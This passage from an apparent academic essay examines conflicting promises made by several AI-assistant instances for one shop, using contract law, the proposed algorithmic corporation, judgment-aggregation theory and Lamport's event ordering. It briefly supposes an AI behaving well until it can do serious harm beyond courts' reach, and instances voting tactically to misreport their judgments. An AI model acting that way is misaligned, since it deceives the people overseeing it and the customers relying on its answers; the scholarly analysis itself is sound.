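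An optional article stops a party from relying on an action by another party's system if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. VIOLIN meets neither condition, so the article doesn't help the shop. A shop that runs many instances without a shared record of promises can expect a double sale sooner or later, and Bilal had no way of knowing about Alice. The article would be more useful to the shop if an instance had sold Bilal a £900 violin for £1.

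Electronic commerce law has a rule against double dealing for certain documents. The American Act lets someone control an electronic promissory note (a transferable promise to pay money) if, among other things, there is a single authoritative copy, so the holder can't give two people control of the same note. No similar rule applies to a promise that an instance makes in a chat.

### Newer rules and draft terms

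Recent legal work has mostly continued in the same direction. A California statute in force since January 2026 bars people who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* (2025) is a template for national legislation. According to an article of the same name in Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, the template is meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including the one on automated contracting.

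Businesses can also agree on their own rules without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer model terms in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. The terms let the parties define an "unexpected outcome" and decide who bears the risk of one. They can base the definition on limits in their contract, what both sides could reasonably expect, or the settings the user chose.

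The choice of definition could change who bears the loss in FRIDAY HOURS. Suppose the three customers are businesses whose contracts allow the firm's assistant to book only hours that are still free. If the definition of an unexpected outcome depends on limits in the contract, the third booking qualifies, and that customer may have to bear the loss. If it depends on reasonable expectations, the booking probably doesn't qualify, since overbooking is a familiar risk. The first definition would let a firm pass the cost of its poor records on to its customers. But another draft term makes each party guarantee that its system's settings match the contract, and the firm may well have broken that guarantee.

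### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A customer misled by a firm's software may also have a claim without a contract, if the firm was careless. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. But the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

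Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

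The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between the $1,630.36 that Moffatt paid and the $979.48 that the flights would have cost at the reduced fare.

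That calculation is a little odd, because damages for misrepresentation should put people where they would have been if nobody had misled them, and Moffatt said they wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price. The tribunal instead treated the reduced fare as the flights' market value, which gave Moffatt roughly what they would have received if the chatbot had made a binding promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Still, the conclusion that a firm is responsible for its own website seems hard to dispute.

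The airline gave Moffatt two inconsistent answers, but it did not promise the same thing to two people. If a court applied the same reasoning to VIOLIN, it would favour the later customer. The first instance told Alice the truth when it said at 10:00 that the violin was available, but the same statement was misleading when the second instance made it to Bilal at 10:05, and a careful shop would have known that. So if the shop sells to Alice, Bilal may have a claim for misrepresentation as well as breach of contract. If it sells to Bilal, Alice can rely only on her contract, because nobody told her anything false. In NO ORDER, neither customer can prove that theirs was the misleading conversation.

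### Whose knowledge counts when programs deal with each other?

Some rules of contract law depend on what the parties knew, which is difficult to establish when nobody was watching the transaction. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). The firm B2C2 used a program to trade the cryptocurrencies ether and bitcoin on Quoine's exchange. Its programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when market data ran short. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

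In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the supply of new prices. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. It bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the ether's market value. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

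A court can sometimes set aside a contract if one side knew the other was making a fundamental mistake. The majority reasoned that these programs did only what their programmers had told them to, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and had set out to exploit this. He hadn't, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing them. Jonathan Mance dissented, and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen at once that it was a fundamental mistake.

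The majority's test is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote the sentence that promised Bilal the violin. A court could look instead at what the shop's owner knew when setting up the assistant. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a similar suggestion, that a person's state of mind could be inferred from a system's design and the circumstances in which they used it. It decided to leave the matter to judges.

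The difference would matter if Bilal had his own AI agent, and it bought the violin despite reading on the shop's website that the violin was reserved. If the law counted only what Bilal knew when he set up the agent, it would treat him as unaware of the reservation, and buyers could avoid notices by having software read them. It seems better to treat a notice that reached his agent as having reached him, since he chose to have the agent read the page. *Quoine* doesn't rule this out, because it concerned mistakes about price rather than notice of someone else's claim. It also didn't involve incompatible contracts, since B2C2 had enough ether to complete every trade.

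### Thin and thick identity

The person behind an assistant on a shop's own website is easy to find, but it can be much harder to find who is behind an AI agent that arrives from elsewhere and disappears after making a deal. Arbel and colleagues use the term *thin identity* for a link between an AI's action and a human who can answer for it. They think the law will need such a link but that it won't be enough. The human may be bankrupt or out of the court's reach, and even a careful owner can't check every decision without losing the benefit of having an agent.

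They therefore want the law to give AI agents incentives of their own, for instance by taking away resources the agents need. This requires *thick identity*, which means dividing AI systems into lasting agents, each with stable and coherent goals. They illustrate the difficulty with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing only one will deter neither. The law has to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

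The instances in VIOLIN could resemble either pair. If each wants the shop to make a sale, they care little which one succeeds, but if each wants to make the sale itself, they are rivals. Since an AI's goals are hard to discover by examining it, Arbel and colleagues propose a legal structure that would encourage AIs to sort themselves into groups with shared goals.

### The algorithmic corporation

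An *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, is a proposed legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a party to lawsuits, but its acts would be legally valid only if they carried its digital certificate. An AI manager would start with an owner key, which would let it do anything the A-corp can do. It could then issue tokens with narrower powers to other instances, such as permission to spend up to $100 or to act until a certain date.

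A public registry would record the A-corp's human owners and the information needed to check its credentials. It could also show what each token permits. A customer's software could then confirm almost instantly that an instance had authority to make a deal.

An instance's act legally counts as the A-corp's only if a valid credential covers it. If one does, the A-corp can't later object that the instance exceeded its role. Attribution depends on the credential, so nobody has to decide whether two instances are the same agent. The A-corp also continues to exist after any single instance ends, as a shop does when an employee leaves.

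The proposal relies on AIs needing resources, especially computing power, to achieve their goals. An A-corp that pays damages has less to spend on those resources, so its managers have a reason to give broad powers only to AIs that share their aims. A-corps whose managers choose badly will tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with coherent goals.

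### Who holds the certificate in VIOLIN?

Suppose the shop is an A-corp. The outcome depends on how its manager gives out tokens:

| Tokens | Is the sale to Alice valid? | Is the sale to Bilal valid? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each instance has its own token to sell anything in stock | Yes | Yes | The A-corp owes the violin to both |
| Both instances use the same token | Yes | Yes | The A-corp owes both, and the token doesn't show which instance made which sale |
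| Only the instance talking with Alice may sell this violin | Yes | No | The A-corp owes it to Alice |
| Only the instance talking with Bilal may sell this violin | No | Yes | The A-corp owes it to Bilal, although Alice came first |

The first two arrangements establish only who owes the obligation. Both instances can hold valid credentials, because a token shows what an instance may do and doesn't change when another instance makes a sale. If Bilal checked the registry, he would learn that the instance could sell violins, but not whether the shop had already promised this one. *How to Count AIs* has no rule for choosing between two properly certified contracts, so the A-corp would need the same rules about possession, notice and damages as any other seller.

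The last two arrangements prevent the conflict, but only because the manager has already decided who may sell the violin. The customer who dealt with the wrong instance gets no contract, even if it was reasonable to trust the shop's website. The rules on apparent authority might have protected that customer. Arbel and colleagues would require businesses to check credentials, which is reasonable, but someone buying one violin may not know to check them.

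In FRIDAY HOURS, three tokens for 4 hours each would all be valid separately, although they add up to 12 hours. A manager who remembered that the technician has only 10 could issue tokens for 4, 4 and 2 hours, and the third customer's booking for 4 hours would then fail the check. The arithmetic has to happen before the manager issues the tokens. (How separate computers can keep such a total up to date is a technical problem of its own.)

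The second row of the table may be fairly common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards for identifying AI agents, cites figures that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the codes that give software access to a service, and only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own. It adds that, because models are easy to copy, a credential can't guarantee that only one instance is using it unless it is tied to particular hardware. A shop that gave out a single token to sell the violin would therefore also have to stop other instances from using a copy of the token.

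Naming the debtor is also less useful if the debtor can't pay. Arbel and colleagues would normally give A-corps limited liability, so that the human owners risk only what they have invested. If Bilal is entitled to £200 and the A-corp has £50 left, he may lose most of his claim. Courts could make the owners pay if the owners had set up the A-corp with too little money, but Bilal would have to bring a harder case to recover a small sum. An ordinary company can leave him in the same position, so he would be worse off only if the owner had previously traded as an individual.

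The proposal's incentives address conflicting promises better. An A-corp that regularly sold the same item twice would lose money, which would give its AI managers a reason to keep better records. A human shop owner already has that reason, so the A-corp helps mainly when AIs decide how to keep records and the human owner can't easily supervise them.

### Objections to the proposal

Arbel and colleagues reply to the worry that they are treating AIs as people with desires and fears. They say they need to assume only that AIs act in ways that tend to bring about certain results, and that AIs adjust their behavior when the costs change. The argument doesn't depend on whether an AI feels anything when it loses money.

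Another worry is that an AI might behave well until its A-corp was rich enough to do serious harm. They reply that AIs would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. AIs that can prosper lawfully also have less to gain by breaking the law, and other A-corps that benefit from trade have a reason to help stop those that do. These replies are reasonable for ordinary misconduct, but the threat of confiscation won't deter an AI that expects to be beyond the courts' reach once it has acted.

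If A-corps came to own much of the economy, humans might also lose wealth and power. Arbel and colleagues answer that the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds. Humans would still have the vote and could limit what A-corps may do. Both protections depend on governments staying strong enough to tax and regulate very wealthy A-corps.

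Arbel and colleagues also discuss opponents of legal status for AIs. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, because such businesses would be useful mainly for crime and could register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues think large countries could prevent this by controlling access to their markets and computing power. Maarten Herbosch has argued that AI agents are too limited, and need too much human guidance, to justify legal personhood. Arbel and colleagues' reply that his argument already looks dated is convincing, since agents have been completing longer and longer tasks without help.

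Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technology and commercial arrangements already restrain AI agents a good deal, and that responsibility should stay with people and the firms that deploy the agents. That seems right for VIOLIN, where the shop is easy to find and could have prevented the double sale. The case for an A-corp is stronger when an agent works for months with little supervision and its owner is hard to trace.

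### The promise to Chen

Current law gives Chen little help. UNCITRAL's Model Law covers only the making and performance of contracts, and a promise never to help anyone rebut an essay is probably not a contract if Chen gave nothing in return. It is also unclear who "uses the system" when someone chats with a general assistant, since Chen and the deployer both do, in different senses.

An A-corp would at least give "I" a definite meaning. If the instance made a binding promise under an A-corp's certificate, the promise would cover every instance acting for that A-corp. Dana's instance would have to refuse if it worked for the same A-corp, but could help if it worked for another one, even if both instances ran on the same model. Without a certificate, the promise would have no legal effect on the A-corp.

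*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the principle that no agent can promise anything on another's behalf. The principle comes from Promise Theory, which defines a promise as any signal of what an agent intends to do, and in which even a door handle "promises" to open a door. Because the principle is about what an agent can control, it supports the narrow reading of "I", in which Chen's instance bound only itself.

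The same principle is less satisfactory for VIOLIN. Burgess holds that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it, but also that people who depend on a promise are responsible for securing what they need, if necessary by accepting several offers. Bilal could protect himself by reserving violins at three shops, but he would then have to cancel two of the reservations, and those shops might have turned away other customers in the meantime.

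## The discursive dilemma and the consistency of a group's commitments

The law can usually bind the deployer, so legal cases rarely depend on whether a model's instances could hold commitments as a group. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in courts and committees. When members vote on several connected questions, the group's answers can contradict one another even if each member's answers are consistent. This matters when a firm combines the answers of several instances, and it means that some conflicts would remain even if every instance knew everything. It doesn't explain VIOLIN, where nobody held a vote.

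### Three judges and three instances

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager imagined three judges hearing a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

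Each judge applies the law correctly to what he or she believes. In this situation, called the *doctrinal paradox*, the defendant wins by two votes to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results.

In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argues that any group that reasons about connected questions can face the same problem, which he calls the *discursive dilemma*. For example, three people who own the company they work for must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection works and everyone can bear the loss. Each owner doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each condition. If the chair takes a show of hands on each condition and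 adopts the conclusion that follows, the company will give up the pay rise against the wishes of all three owners.

Now suppose the music shop uses three instances as a panel and asks all of them about both orders:

| | Accept Alice's order? | Accept Bilal's order? | Accept both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Instance 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Instance 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

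The panel accepts each order but refuses to accept both, although every instance is consistent. Instance 3 presumably thinks the shop can get a second violin in time.

The example depends on that belief. Any two majorities of the same panel share at least one member, so if the panel accepts both orders, some member must have accepted both. If all three instances know that there is only one violin and no way to get another, none of them will accept both orders, so the panel can't either.

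The overbooking in FRIDAY HOURS can happen even if no instance is optimistic. Suppose three instances vote on three 4-hour bookings, and all know the technician has only 10 hours. Each votes to accept two bookings, and each rejects a different one. Every booking then gets two of the three votes, so the panel accepts 12 hours of work, a total that every member would have rejected. More information wouldn't help, because the instances already know how many hours are available and what each customer wants.

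### Why no voting rule always works

List and Pettit (2002) prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting rule can solve this problem while meeting three conditions that majority voting meets. Their theorem covers any group of two or more that has to judge at least two separate statements, such as "accept Alice's order" and "accept Bilal's order", together with the combined statement "accept both" and its denial.

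The first condition, *universal domain*, requires the rule to work for every combination of views that rational members might hold. *Anonymity* means that it makes no difference who holds which view. *Systematicity* means that the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

List and Pettit also want the group to be as rational as its members. Its judgments should be *complete* (for each statement, it accepts either the statement or its denial), *consistent* (it never accepts both), and *deductively closed* (it accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted). List and Pettit prove that no rule meeting the three earlier conditions always produces such judgments.

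The violin panel shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the panel accepts a statement can depend only on how many members support it. "Accept Alice's order", "accept Bilal's order" and "don't accept both" each have the support of two instances, so the panel has to accept all three or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the panel accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "accept both", because it has rejected "don't accept both". But "accept both" implies "accept Alice's order", which the panel has also rejected.

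The argument extends to any larger panel with an odd number of members. If new members join in pairs, with one accepting both orders and the other rejecting both, the three statements still have equal support. In a panel with an even number of members, half can support "accept both" while the others support its denial. The rule must then treat the statement and its denial alike, so the panel adopts both or neither.

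### Ways around the theorem

A group can escape the dilemma by giving up one of the conditions, and the two best-known methods correspond to the court's two ways of voting. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* defines both. In the *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on each reason and derives its conclusion from the results. In the *conclusion-based procedure*, it votes only on the conclusion and takes no collective view of the reasons. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because the group's conclusion no longer depends on what members think of that conclusion.

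If the shop treats the two orders as premises and its panel votes on each separately, the panel accepts both, and the shop needs a second violin. If the panel votes only on whether to accept both, it votes no, but it hasn't chosen which customer to refuse. A court can decide who wins without settling its reasons, but the shop still has to give Alice and Bilal an answer.

Another method picks the consistent set of answers that is closest to what the members said. For the violin panel, this produces a tie, because accepting only Alice's order, accepting only Bilal's and accepting both would each mean changing four of the nine answers in the table.

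It can also be unclear which questions are the premises because, as List and Pettit point out, one person's premise may be another's conclusion. A salesperson might start from the individual orders and work out how many violins the shop needs, while a stock manager would start from the number of violins.

A group could instead require more than a majority. List and Pettit report that a group voting on *k* questions will never contradict itself if it accepts a statement only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support it. Suppose the panel in FRIDAY HOURS votes on the three bookings and on whether to pay for a second technician. With these four questions, a statement needs more than three-quarters of the votes, which in a panel of three means all of them. Each booking has only two votes, so the panel would accept none of them, even though the technician has 10 free hours.

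Majority voting also gives consistent results when the members can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes stand on one side and those who say no stand on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the middle member, whose views are consistent. Instances that differed only in how cautious they were about taking orders might line up like this. The panel in FRIDAY HOURS can't, because each booking has a different lone opponent, and more than two lone opponents can't all stand at the ends of the line.

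The group could also let one member decide whenever there is a conflict. That is easy to arrange with software, and it guarantees consistent answers if the chosen instance is consistent. But the firm loses much of what it wanted from a panel, since the other instances' views no longer count when they disagree.

### When a group votes on one question after another

Most groups settle their questions over time. Pettit notes that a group may vote on apparently unrelated matters for months, with members voting for different reasons, and then reach a question already settled by its earlier votes. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to reduce other spending, and it has little choice because of its earlier promises.

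List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, studies a procedure for such groups that he calls "priority-to-the-past". The group considers the questions one at a time, in some order. If the statements it has already accepted settle the next question, it follows them, whatever the members now think. Otherwise it follows the vote. The group can't contradict itself, because it never accepts a statement that conflicts with earlier ones.

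This is priority in time within a group, and the order of the questions can decide the result. The three violin instances give these results if they keep the same opinions throughout:

| Order of the questions | Orders accepted |
|---|---|
| Alice, Bilal, both | Both |
| Bilal, Alice, both | Both |
| Alice, both, Bilal | Alice's only |
| Both, Alice, Bilal | Alice's only |
| Bilal, both, Alice | Bilal's only |
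| Both, Bilal, Alice | Bilal's only |

Whichever customer the panel considers first gets the violin, provided the panel rules out accepting both orders before it considers the second customer. Neither customer is likely to ask whether the shop can accept both orders, so the shop would have to add that question to the panel's agenda.

List gives the example of a government with three members. None of them wants to raise taxes, and they agree that without a tax rise they could increase spending on any two of education, health care and defence, but not on all three. Each member supports a different pair. If they vote on taxes first, they reject a tax rise, approve more spending on education and health care, and then have to refuse more for defence. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and have to raise taxes, which every member opposed.

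FRIDAY HOURS has the same structure, with paying for a second technician in place of raising taxes. If the firm rules out a second technician before taking bookings, it gives the first two customers their hours and refuses the third. If it takes the bookings first, it has to pay for a second technician, whom none of the instances wanted.

List proves that deciding the questions in different orders can lead to contradictory results exactly when the group's separate votes are inconsistent with one another. The earlier theorem implies that no rule giving every member equal weight can always prevent this if the group must reach a verdict on every question.

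This gives power to whoever sets the agenda. A firm that preferred the third customer could ask about that booking earlier. Voters can also affect the result by misrepresenting their views. Suppose the firm has ruled out a second technician, and one instance would accept the second and third bookings but cares most about the third. If that instance votes against the second booking, the panel rejects it and has room for the third. In NO ORDER, the panel can still put one customer's question first, but then the choice of sequence determines who gets the violin.

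List also mentions the opposite rule, under which a group follows its latest vote and revises whatever conflicts with it. That may be sensible for opinions, since a committee wrongs nobody by changing its mind about a candidate's teaching. But once the shop has made Alice a promise, only she can release the shop from it, so the shop shouldn't revise the promise as it would an opinion. Priority to the past therefore suits promises better than it suits most judgments. It can stop the panel from making a second, conflicting promise, but if the panel makes one anyway, that promise may still be binding.

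### Precedent as a test

Judges often have to work out what an earlier court committed itself to, even when its members disagreed about the reasons. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), the United States Supreme Court considered a law that let residents of Washington, D.C. sue citizens of the states in federal court. Five of the nine justices upheld it. Three of the five thought Congress could pass the law even though D.C. wasn't a state, and the other two thought D.C. counted as a state for this purpose. A majority of the nine rejected each argument. In dissent, Felix Frankfurter complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result".

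*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses cases like this to test whether people treat the Supreme Court as a single rational agent. In the cases it examines, a majority agreed on a main reason for the decision but disagreed about why that reason was correct. A rational person who relied on a reason would also be committed to whatever supported it. So if later judges see the court as a single rational agent, they should give the supporting arguments as much weight as the main reason.

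The study covers 14 decisions and uses GPT-5, an AI model, to classify later citations as positive, negative or neutral. Later courts treated the main reason more favourably than the lead opinion's supporting argument in 9 cases and less favourably in 3, with 2 ties. They treated it more favourably than the concurring opinion's rival argument in 11 cases and less favourably in 2, with 1 tie. The study concludes that judges trace the court's commitments to what most of its members accepted, and don't credit the court with a mind of its own.

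The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The main reason did better than both supporting arguments in only 7 of the 14 cases. A test of whether it generally does better than both gives a p-value of 0.073, or 0.212 if ties count against it. The pattern also has another explanation. Since 1977, the Supreme Court has told lower courts to interpret a split decision using the narrowest ground among the justices who supported the outcome. Judges who follow that instruction will discount arguments that only a minority accepted, whatever they think about group minds.

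Still, it seems that a group can be committed to a decision without being committed to each member's reasons for it. Suppose two instances on a panel vote to accept Bilal's order, one because it expects a delivery of violins and the other because it expects Alice to cancel. The shop has promised Bilal a violin but hasn't promised him that either prediction is true.

### When instances vote and when they don't

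VIOLIN isn't a discursive dilemma. Majority voting produces the paradox only when at least three voters answer the same questions, and VIOLIN has two instances, each dealing with a different customer. List and Pettit's theorem covers groups of two, but it assumes that each member has a view on every question. Nobody asked the instance talking with Alice whether to accept Bilal's order, and nobody combined the two instances' answers.

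The conflict in VIOLIN also depends on the second instance not knowing about the first promise, whereas a discursive dilemma can arise even when every voter is fully informed.

One could describe the shop as using a voting rule that accepts an order if any one instance accepts it. That rule is riskier than majority voting because different instances can accept Alice's order and Bilal's. If each sale needed approval from two of three instances, both sales could go through only if at least one instance approved both, and that instance would refuse if it knew there was only one violin. But this works only if the same three instances judge both orders and remember their decisions, since three new instances at 10:05 would know no more about Alice's order than one did.

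The theory fits much better when a firm runs a model several times on one question and takes the most common answer. People do this to reduce random mistakes, and it may work well for a single question. But if the firm in FRIDAY HOURS did it separately for each booking, it could accept all three. It would be safer to have each run propose a complete schedule and then choose one by vote. The vote might be tied, but the winning schedule would fit into 10 hours because a single run had planned all of it.

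The dilemma can also mislead someone who polls many runs to discover a model's policy. In OWN CONDUCT, suppose a developer asks 90 new instances whether the promise to Chen means that Dana's instance should refuse her. Thirty say the promise is binding but covers only Chen's conversation. Thirty say its words cover every instance, but it isn't binding because one instance can't promise for the others. The remaining 30 say it is binding and covers every instance, so Dana's instance should refuse.

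These answers match the three judges' answers about the contract. Sixty instances answer that the promise is binding, 60 that it covers Dana's conversation, and 60 that Dana can have her rebuttal. The developer will conclude that the model's policy is to refuse Dana if it asks only about the first two points, and to help her if it asks only about the rebuttal.

Dana will talk with only one instance, so neither conclusion describes what she will experience. If instances act on the views they gave in the poll, she has a two-thirds chance of getting help. The majority's answer becomes a policy in a fuller sense only if the developer trains or instructs the model to follow it.

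### Could a panel make a promise of its own?

Pettit thinks that groups with lasting purposes have to keep their judgments consistent over time, and that they often do this by overruling their members. The company in his example can even adopt a plan that every member opposes. Since its view then differs from all of theirs, Pettit concludes from the dilemma that such a group is an agent with a mind of its own. If he is right, a panel of instances that kept its judgments consistent might be another candidate for the promisor, along with the instance, the model and the deployer.

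Lars Moen disagrees because group members don't always vote sincerely. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) considers a committee that will give a junior academic tenure only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both, another thinks she is good only at research, and a third thinks she is good only at teaching. If the committee uses the premise-based procedure and everyone votes honestly, each premise passes by two votes to one and she gets tenure.

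But suppose the two members who oppose tenure care most about the outcome and know how the others will vote. Each can vote against her on both research and teaching, and then she doesn't get tenure, just as she wouldn't if the committee voted directly on it. If they instead care most about the committee's view of her research and teaching, they can support tenure in a direct vote so that the committee has no reason to change that view. She then gets tenure under either procedure. Moen concludes that the members' preferences determine the result, whereas Pettit's argument requires the group's procedure to affect it.

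Tactical voting can also make a group hold beliefs that all its members know to be false. Moen imagines a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose policies to cut emissions, so they vote against the claim to keep the party from having a reason to support those policies. As a result, the party officially denies the claim. Moen thinks we can understand this only by looking at the members' motives, and that treating the party as a rational agent would hide what happened.

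List and Pettit suggest two remedies for tactical voting. A group could choose a procedure that gives its members no reason to lie, such as the premise-based procedure when members care about the premises. Or it could encourage a culture in which people approve of honest voting. Moen replies that the first remedy leaves the members' preferences in control, and that the second works only if members know one another's real views and disapprove of tactical votes, which is unlikely when most of them like the result.

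His objection seems less serious for separate runs of a model. They usually can't see one another's votes, and a run with no stake in the outcome has little reason to misreport its judgment. But a firm could give them a stake, for example by telling them to avoid double sales above all else. If the violin panel then used the premise-based procedure, Instance 1 might vote against Alice's order and Instance 2 against Bilal's. Both orders would fail, and the shop would keep a violin it could have sold to either customer.

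Brian Flanagan accepts that groups can act but denies that they have to be rational in the way individuals are. In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (2017), he starts from a dilemma that Pettit also recognises. The intentions we attribute to groups can't all be rational and all follow from the members' views by a fixed rule. Pettit concludes that some group intentions don't follow from such a rule, while Flanagan concludes that some aren't rational.

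Flanagan argues that we can learn what a person intends by asking, without knowing anything about what happens in their brain. But a group can't speak for itself, so we have to look at its members' votes, which reveal the group's intention only if we know the rule for counting them. Any group intention that we can identify must therefore follow from a rule, even when the rule produces inconsistent results. He points out that people attribute decisions to courts in this way, including when the majority's reasons conflict with the decision.

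List and Pettit describe a more reflective procedure, in which a group that notices an inconsistency votes on which judgment to change. Flanagan replies that this is simply another rule, and one that courts don't normally use. The procedure might not help the violin panel either, because if each instance voted for the change that matched its own original answers, accepting only Alice's order, accepting only Bilal's and accepting both would get one vote each.

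Pettit's account of spokespersons gives a better answer. In a later passage that *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* quotes, he says that spokespersons have the authority to dictate what the group intends, so they can't excuse themselves afterwards by saying that they got the group's mind wrong. That is a plausible account of promises, since someone who promises on a group's behalf creates a commitment as well as reporting a view. If an authorised instance has told Bilal that the violin is his, he doesn't need to know how the shop counts votes.

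However, authority of this kind doesn't make the group's commitments consistent unless its spokespersons coordinate. In VIOLIN, two instances speak for the shop with equal authority, so the promise to Bilal is the shop's own for the same reason the promise to Alice is.

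## Computer science on ordering and preventing conflicting commitments

Instances that speak for one shop can coordinate only by exchanging messages or checking a shared record. Computer scientists have studied both methods since the 1970s, because banks and airlines run many machines that can change the same accounts and bookings. Their results show which conflicts instances can't prevent without checking first, and the drawbacks of checking.

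### What "first" means on separate machines

A rule that favours the earlier promise needs some way to tell which promise was earlier. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined an order of events that doesn't depend on clocks. He considers a set of processes, each of which does one thing after another, as a single instance does. One event *happened before* another if:

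1. both belong to the same process and the first came earlier in it,
2. the first is the sending of a message and the second is the arrival of that message, or
3. a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second.

In Lamport's definition, one event happened before another only if the first could have influenced the second. If neither happened before the other, the events are *concurrent*.

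Suppose one instance promises the violin to Alice (A1) and then sends a message about it (A2). Another instance greets Bilal (B1), receives the message (B2) and then answers his request (B3). The chain A1 → A2 → B2 → B3 puts the promise to Alice before the answer to Bilal, so the second instance can take the promise into account. But no chain connects A1 and B1 in either direction, so if the second instance had promised Bilal the violin in its greeting, the two promises would have been concurrent.

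In VIOLIN no message passes between the instances, so the promises are concurrent in Lamport's sense even though they are five minutes apart. Only the machines' clocks show that Alice came first. Lamport estimates that a typical quartz clock gains or loses about one part in a million, which is less than a tenth of a second a day. That error is far smaller than five minutes, so the clocks are accurate enough if somebody sets them properly. In NO ORDER the gap is smaller than the clocks' error, so neither messages nor clocks can show which promise came first.

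Timestamps can still put requests in the wrong order when people communicate outside the system. In one of Lamport's examples, someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a request on another. The friend's request can get the earlier timestamp because the phone call wasn't a message within the system. Similarly, if the shop's clocks were a minute apart, Alice could text Bilal that she had just got the last violin, and Bilal could rush to another instance and get a promise with an earlier time on it. Lamport suggests giving the first person a timestamp to pass on, so that the second request gets a later one. The shop could print the time on Alice's receipt, but Bilal would have little reason to mention it, since it would show that Alice came first.

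### What a tie-break can do

Lamport also shows how to put all the events in a single order. Each process numbers its events with a counter that goes up between them. Every message carries the sender's current number, and the receiver moves its counter past it, so if one event happened before another, it has a lower number. A fixed ranking of the processes, such as machine 1 before machine 2, breaks ties.

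An event with a lower number did not necessarily happen earlier. If Alice's machine has been busy and its counter is at 400, while Bilal's is at 20, Bilal's promise gets the lower number even if Alice got hers an hour before. Lamport points out that different clocks can produce different complete orders, and that the events themselves determine only the "happened before" relation.

A tie-break would still be useful in NO ORDER. Every machine that has the same list of promises will pick the same winner, so the warehouse won't send the violin to Alice while the till sells it to Bilal. But if Alice wins, she wins because an engineer numbered her machine 1. The moral argument for favouring an earlier promise was mainly that its recipient had relied on it for longer, which isn't true of Alice here. The tie-break is more like a coin toss, and a rather unfair one if customers on machine 1 win every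 tie. A new random draw for each tie would be better. The loser may still have a binding promise, since a tie-break only settles who gets the violin.

Picking a winner afterwards also doesn't prevent the second promise, but a method of Lamport's could. A process that needs a shared resource sends a numbered request to all the others, then waits until its request is the earliest on its own list and it has received a later-numbered message from every other process. The method needs no central machine, but if one process fails, the others wait forever. That would make it unworkable for a shop whose instances stop whenever a customer closes the chat.

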